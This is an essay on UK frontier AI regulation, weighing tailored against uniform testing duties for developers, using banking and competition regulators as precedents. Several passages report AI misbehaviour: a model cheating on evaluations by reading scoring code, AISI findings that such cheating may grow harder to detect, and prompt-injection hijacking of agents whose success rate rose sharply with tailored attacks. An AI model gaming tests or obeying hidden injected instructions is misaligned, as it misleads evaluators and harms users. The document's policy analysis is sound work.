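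The PRA normally has to consult the public before changing its rulebook, but not before imposing a requirement on one bank. It sends the bank a notice with reasons, considers the bank's response, and can make the requirement take effect immediately if necessary. The bank can take the decision to a tribunal. This procedure is much faster than the CMA's and would suit a testing regulator that had to add a test within days.

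There is reasonable evidence that individual requirements change what banks do. British regulators had long set different capital requirements for different banks, and a 2014 study by the economists Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that banks lent less when the regulator raised their requirements. But branches of foreign banks, which were outside the British capital rules, lent more and replaced about a third of the lost lending. The study measured lending, not safety, so it doesn't show that the requirements prevented any failures. The findings suggest that binding only some firms will push part of the activity towards others, which is a reason to give every frontier developer some common duties.

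Individual supervision also depends heavily on how well the supervisor does its job. In June 2007 the PRA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate its capital needs. The bank responded by planning a higher dividend. By September, customers were queuing outside its branches to withdraw their savings. Northern Rock's immediate problem was a shortage of cash, which more capital might not have cured, but the regulator's 2008 review found that it had supervised the bank poorly. The regulator could have imposed tougher terms but had not recognised the need.

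The figures a regulator relies on can also be wrong. In January 2019 Metro Bank disclosed that it had given some commercial loans too low a risk weight, and so had needed more capital than it reported. The PRA fined it £5.4 million for the reporting failures in December 2021, nearly three years later. An AI regulator that tailored its tests to what a developer said about its own model would run the same risk, and a mistake could matter within weeks. The PRA can commission a "skilled person" to check a bank's figures, a power much like the CMA's, but it first has to suspect that they need checking.

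## Whether tailored or uniform testing duties suit frontier AI better

Most British proposals for an AI law specify which developers it should cover and who should administer it. Few address whether each developer should have its own rules, and none appears to use the 2024 Act as a model for testing.

### Who has proposed what

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The previous Conservative government had already set out a case for targeted, binding requirements on developers. In January 2025 Labour ministers agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said they would shortly consult on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). On 4 June 2026, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden was still asking when the consultation would start, in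 a House of Lords debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026).

Ministers have since sounded less keen. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October he was saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, which a lawyer at CMS said was an overstatement. Even if Narayan were right, a limit on training in Britain would not affect the American models that AISI tests.

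A regulator can cover only a handful of companies and still give them all the same duties, as most proposals tend to do. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie wants a new regulator to enforce the promises that leading developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. Enforcing those promises as they stand would let each company choose its own thresholds, much as California's law does.

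The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) also starts from the Seoul promises but warns that some would be hard to turn into law. It recommends broad principles in the statute, with experts and regulators working out the technical details.

In the June debate, Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd asked for a single set of principles with adjustments for each sector. Lord Harper wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body. The bill was not drawn in the ballot, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that he later sought amendments on AISI's powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He told peers he wanted to stop a future government from closing or repurposing AISI overnight. Protecting AISI in this way would still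 leave open what developers must do to support its testing.

Two other proposals come closer to rules for individual companies. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a three-tier licensing regime. A licence could carry conditions for one developer, although sorting developers into tiers is closer to a uniform scheme. Alex Sobel MP proposed emergency powers to shut down a particular AI system or data centre, with the operator able to challenge the order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Such an order would apply to one system, but it would not be a test.

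The government may have gone further than any of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical UnHerd article, says ministers tabled a clause to the Cyber Bill in October. In her account, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and make them run tests, with sanctions for refusing. It could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

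Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a far more modest amendment of 19 October, which is probably the same one. It says the amendment would help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen, and that secondary legislation and consultation would follow. When 10 Downing Street described the Bill in November, it did not mention a power to test models. If Smith is right, ministers were seeking wide discretion to order tests from individual developers, but her article alone is weak evidence for that.

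In the June debate, the day after the CMA imposed its first requirement on Google, Lord Black of Brentwood cited Google's response as proof that large technology companies "will not flee" from proportionate regulation. Lord Clement-Jones mentioned the same requirement while arguing that existing frameworks were not enough. Neither peer suggested copying the regime for AI testing. The OECD treats the 2024 Act as a way to deal with market power in AI.

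The argument for an AI version of the Act therefore has to draw on separate sources. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating whole companies but take no position on how strict the requirements should be. The Tony Blair Institute argues for keeping technical detail out of the statute.

### The case for tailored duties

With so few frontier developers, a regulator would have only six or seven sets of rules to write. That would be manageable.

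The products also differ in ways that affect testing, such as whether customers can retrain the model. A uniform list either includes tests that are uninformative for some models or leaves out tests that are vital for others.

A regulator can also change a tailored rule without a new Act of Parliament. Home Office minister Lord Hanson of Flint made a similar argument for flexible powers over chatbots, saying there was "no stable technological line" between one category of chatbot and another, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. He was arguing for letting a minister rewrite general rules, but a regulator writing rules for one company would have the same problem with definitions.

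Perhaps the best argument for tailored duties is that testers learn about particular developers. The technology minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers in June that AISI had tested over 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Under tailored rules, a weakness that AISI found in one model could become a compulsory test for that developer's next one. Under a uniform duty, the regulator would have to rely on the developer to test for it again voluntarily, or impose the test on every developer.

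### The case for uniform duties

A uniform duty applies from the day the law takes effect. The 2024 Act created a power to make rules, but more than 20 months passed before a company had to comply with one. Baroness Kidron objected to the government's chatbot amendment on these grounds, saying it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". She also thought it inappropriate that one person in one department could rewrite what Parliament had spent years debating.

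Uniform duties also cover a company that has just reached the frontier, without anyone having to study it first. This is probably the strongest argument for uniformity, because the regulator may know least about the developer most likely to surprise it.

Developers would also know what to expect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* reports that a group of experts thought predictable rules make compliance easier and help innovation. A developer could plan a British release months ahead, before finishing the model.

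Smith argues that Britain must not discourage those releases. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no compulsory testing, so its 7% must have had other causes. The figures are a reason to keep tests short and predictable, but they don't show how much a testing law would add to the delays.

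Common duties would not be very new to developers either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international rules and finds that nearly all require developers to secure their models and many require incident reports.

Finally, uniform duties leave companies less to negotiate, because a company can lobby Parliament over the wording of a statute but can't then ask for terms of its own.

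### Combining the two

In a two-layer regime, the statute would set duties for every covered developer and the regulator could add conditions for one of them. The division might look like this:

| Subject | Duty on every covered developer | Possible condition for one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Give AISI the model before release | Use a secure connection, or supply the weights |
| Tests | Take a common set under common conditions | Take extra tests that fit the product or follow up an earlier finding |
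| Release | Wait until AISI confirms that testing is complete | Release in stages, with further tests between them |
| Incidents | Report serious ones by a fixed deadline | Supply regular figures on misuse |
| Internal use | Tell the regulator about major new capabilities | Test before routine use by staff |

The common duties would have to be specific enough to apply without an individual notice. If Parliament left them vague and expected the regulator to fill the gaps, a new developer would have almost no duties until the regulator had written its notice. The regulator should also not be able to use an individual notice to lower the common standard.

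That limit matters because governments sometimes tailor rules to weaken them. In December 2025 a minister described plans for an AI growth lab that would make "targeted regulatory modifications" so that businesses could try new products, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). There may be good reasons to relax a rule for a small trial, but Clement-Jones warned in June 2026 that successful trials under a related Bill could lead ministers to disapply laws permanently. A frontier developer would have an obvious reason to ask for similar treatment.

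The main objection to two layers is that they mean more paperwork and more arguments about which rule applies. The nuclear industry, which has both common and individual requirements, shows that this burden can become excessive. An AI regulator could limit the problem by issuing a notice only where the common duties fail to cover something specific to a developer, so some developers might never need one.

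Individual notices could also improve the common set. Suppose the regulator first requires Alder, the fictional developer of closed models, to run a test because its models are unusually good at attacking networks. When other developers' models become equally good at this, the regulator could move the test into the common set and delete it from Alder's notice.

### Would tailored rules arrive in time?

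The CMA took 236 days from designating Google's search business to imposing its first requirement. In that time Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Those six major models average about one every 39 days, not counting other developers' models or smaller updates.

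If an AI regulator had started designing its first test when the CMA designated Google, and had worked at the CMA's pace, all six models would have been released before the test became compulsory. At least one of them, Mythos Preview, was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic restricted access to it.

However, the CMA's figure is for writing a first rule. Once a well-drafted rule is in force, it covers each new model automatically. The regulator then needs to keep up with one developer at a time, rather than the whole industry. Anthropic's three models came out two to two and a half months apart. A public consultation on a changed notice could take about a month, so it could just about fit between releases, and changing a confidential list of tests would take only days.

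This reply works for developers the regulator already covers, but common duties are needed for newcomers and for the months before the first notices are ready. A statute alone would depend on Parliament for regular updates. That would be rash, because ministers promised a consultation in January 2025 and had announced no frontier AI bill by the beginning of December 2026.

Counting how often a developer produces a model materially more dangerous than its last would be better than counting releases. Researchers could start with the models that set records on a common scale, such as the Capabilities Index of the research group Epoch AI, then check which brought new dangers. If a regulator usually took longer to change a notice than a developer took to produce such a model, individual notices would have little speed advantage over a statute.

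### Would the regulator know enough?

A regulator needs to know more to tailor duties than to set a uniform one, because it has to decide which differences between developers matter. The Tony Blair Institute identifies the information gap between developers and government as an enforcement problem, and the gap is widest for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

The UK government is one of the few that could write a sensible test for one company, so it is unusually well placed to answer this objection. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100. AISI also has a record, from its past tests, of how particular developers' models and safeguards behave.

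But AISI has that knowledge, and the Commons committee wants the regulator to be a separate body. Ritchie goes further and suggests strict limits on what information AISI can share, so that developers don't fear that anything they tell it will reach the regulator. He compares this with the arrangements in financial services. However, a regulator that can't see AISI's findings can't base tests on them. AISI could partly solve this by recommending tests to the regulator without sharing everything it had learned in private.

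Tailoring could also penalise developers that disclose weaknesses. If Alder tells AISI about a weakness and the regulator adds a test to its notice, Alder faces another delay, while a rival that kept quiet about the same weakness does not. Similarly, Ritchie argues that under voluntary testing, a company that learns of a new risk from AISI could become liable for negligence if it does nothing, so it may prefer not to find out. A two-layer regime could avoid penalising disclosure by adding the new test to the common set whenever other developers might have the same weakness. It would still need penalties for developers that hide what they know.

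*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles because the risks are poorly understood and developers are best placed to improve safety methods. It also recommends that regulators build expertise and closely monitor how developers follow the principles, and that requirements should probably become more specific over time. This is good advice for a regulator new to the subject, but AISI has had three years to learn and should be able to specify tests from the start in some areas, such as cyber attacks.

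AISI could find out whether tailoring is worthwhile by reviewing its past evaluations. For each serious problem, it could ask whether a standard set of tests would have found it, or whether the testers needed to know something about that developer. If the standard set would have found nearly all of these problems, the regulator should use it and put the time saved into testing more models.

### Capture and political pressure

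A regulator captured by an industry protects the companies it is supposed to control. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, as SCL reported. Tailored rules seem likely to increase that risk. The regulator would deal constantly with the same few companies' legal teams over details that hardly anyone else understood, and its staff might hope to work for those companies later.

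The CMA's record is mixed evidence for this worry, because the CMA made concessions to Google but also made the publisher rule stricter. The published papers can't show whether it would have asked for more initially if the companies had been weaker.

Uniform laws can get weaker too. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unreasonably dangerous models before taking effect, but that was a single public change that applied to everyone. With individual notices, a company can ask for a concession at every review, and its rivals will then ask for the same.

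Pressure from governments is harder to assess. The White House reportedly asked two named companies to hold their models back from AISI, and it could as easily ask a regulator to soften one company's notice. A statutory duty would be harder to trade away because Parliament would have to change it. But it might provoke a bigger dispute, since Washington could object to the whole law. British ministers can also apply pressure. They replaced the CMA's chair in 2025, and Clement-Jones told peers in June that a planned competition reform Bill further threatened the CMA's independence.

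Tailored duties are probably more vulnerable to regulatory capture than uniform ones, and the best protection is to limit what developers can bargain over. The regulator could negotiate the form of access or the order of the tests, but should have no power to excuse a developer from testing.

Because the CMA publishes drafts, responses and final decisions, someone could list the changes each party requested and compare how often the CMA agreed. A high success rate for Google would not prove regulatory capture, because some of its objections were valid. It would be more worrying if the CMA repeatedly accepted Google's claims about cost without checking them. Outsiders couldn't study confidential AI tests in the same way, so a parliamentary committee or an auditor with security clearance would have to review a sample.

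### Comparing the results of different tests

Ministers will want to know which models are too dangerous to release. If AISI gives different tests to Alder and Birch, the fictional developer that publishes its weights, it may be unable to say whose model is more dangerous. The House of Commons committee complained that developers already use different safety thresholds. A regulator that chose different tests for each developer could make such inconsistency official policy.

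Yet giving everyone the same test does not solve the problem, because small changes in how testers run it can greatly change the result. In January 2025 the American government's AI safety institute published an exercise on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time against an agent using one of Anthropic's models, and an official who saw only that figure would have thought the agent fairly safe. But when testers from the American institute and AISI wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest worked 81% of the time.

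The exercise is also good evidence for tailoring, because the testers learned much more by writing attacks for the model they were testing. But the 81% figure would be a poor basis for comparing that model with one tested only against the older attacks.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a simulated network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 5% with one attempt, 40% with 10 and 92% with 50. Alder's model could look much safer than Birch's simply because AISI gave it fewer attempts.

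Models can also cheat, which distorts scores on some tests more than others. In 2025 METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of tasks and in fewer than 1% on another. METR thought the main reason was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI research suggesting that cheating could become harder to detect as models become more capable. Two developers' models could therefore get the same score on the same test even though one solved the tasks and the other cheated.

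A common set of tests with fixed conditions would fix much of this. AISI would give every model the same tools, number of attempts and amount of computing power, and check a sample of runs for cheating. Exam boards similarly put some of the same questions in different papers so that they can place the marks on one scale. The individual tests would supplement the common set, and AISI would report them separately.

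Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, could become the industry standard. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is expected to publish proposed international technical standards before the next G20 meeting. Shared software makes tests easier to repeat, but testers still have to agree on the settings.

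Common tests also have a weakness, because every developer can train for tests it knows it will face, and one leak could spoil the results for the whole industry. AISI would need to replace questions regularly but keep a few old ones to compare models over time.

AISI could check whether tailored tests make the models harder to compare by running Alder's model through Birch's tests and Birch's model through Alder's, as far as the products allow. If both sets of tests ranked the models in the same order, ministers need not worry much about the differences between the tests. If the order changed, they should base any comparison on the common set of tests.

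### Treating like cases alike

In a market where a major model comes out about every 39 days, a company can lose customers by delaying a release. Under its example notice, Birch would wait eight weeks, twice as long as Alder. On average, at least one rival would release a major model in that time.

Birch has to wait longer because it can't recall its model, and the same is true of any developer that publishes weights. If another developer published the weights of an equally capable model and had to wait only 20 days, the regulator would have to point to another difference between the two developers or change one of the notices.

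The regulator could avoid most such disputes by publishing in advance a list of which product features lead to which conditions. Any developer that published its weights would get the longer period, and any developer whose staff used untested models would get a rule on internal use. The regulator could still depart from the list but would have to give reasons. A company that thought a rival had better terms could take the published parts of both notices to a tribunal. If the difference lay in the confidential tests, the tribunal would need to see those in private.

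At that point the tailoring starts to look like a uniform scheme with more categories, which seems fine because most differences between developers come from features that others could share. The regulator would still need individual conditions for a weakness found in only one company.

Uniform duties aren't automatically fair either. If a set of tests costs £10 million, Alder would pay 0.05% of its £20 billion turnover, while a newcomer with turnover of £200 million would pay 5%. Lord Young of Acton warned peers that red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments and penalise "scrappy upstarts". TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* makes the same point about OpenAI's support for mandatory rules on the biggest developers, noting that a rich company can easily afford expensive independent tests.

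Lower fees for small companies would answer most of this objection. Easier tests would be a poor solution, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. The levy on developers could fund AISI's work on a newcomer, though the newcomer would still have to pay its own engineers and accept the delay.

After two or three years, anyone with access to the notices could check how fair they had been. Developers with similar products and similar results on the common tests should have had similar waits and conditions. If a company's size, nationality or number of lawyers explained the differences better than its products and test results did, that would be evidence of unfair treatment.

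### When a rule comes too late

Competition law is a poor guide to the harm delay can do in frontier AI testing. A late rule on choice screens can still help remaining or new search engines, but a late safety test may achieve nothing, because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned, it is difficult to stop a model's dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. SCL reports that weak safeguards for irreversible releases were among the ten gaps the Commons committee identified.

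Waiting also costs money. Suppose Alder's new model would raise its £20 billion of annual sales by a tenth. A delay of 20 working days, or four weeks, would cost it about £150 million in sales. If a successful attack using the model would cost the UK £10 billion, the test would have to reduce the chance of that attack by about 1.5 percentage points to be worth the wait. The £150 million is a high estimate, because some customers would buy later.

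The result also depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If Alder could prevent half the damage by withdrawing its model at the first sign of trouble, the test would protect the UK against only the other £5 billion, and would need to reduce the chance of an attack by about 3 percentage points to justify the wait. Birch couldn't prevent any of the damage this way, so the same wait is easier to justify for its model. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but the comparison supports a longer test for a model that its developer can't withdraw.

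If an AI regulator imposed no duties on Birch while drafting its notice, the regulator might finish after thousands of people had downloaded the model. So the common duty to wait for AISI's tests would have to apply to Birch in full until the notice was ready.
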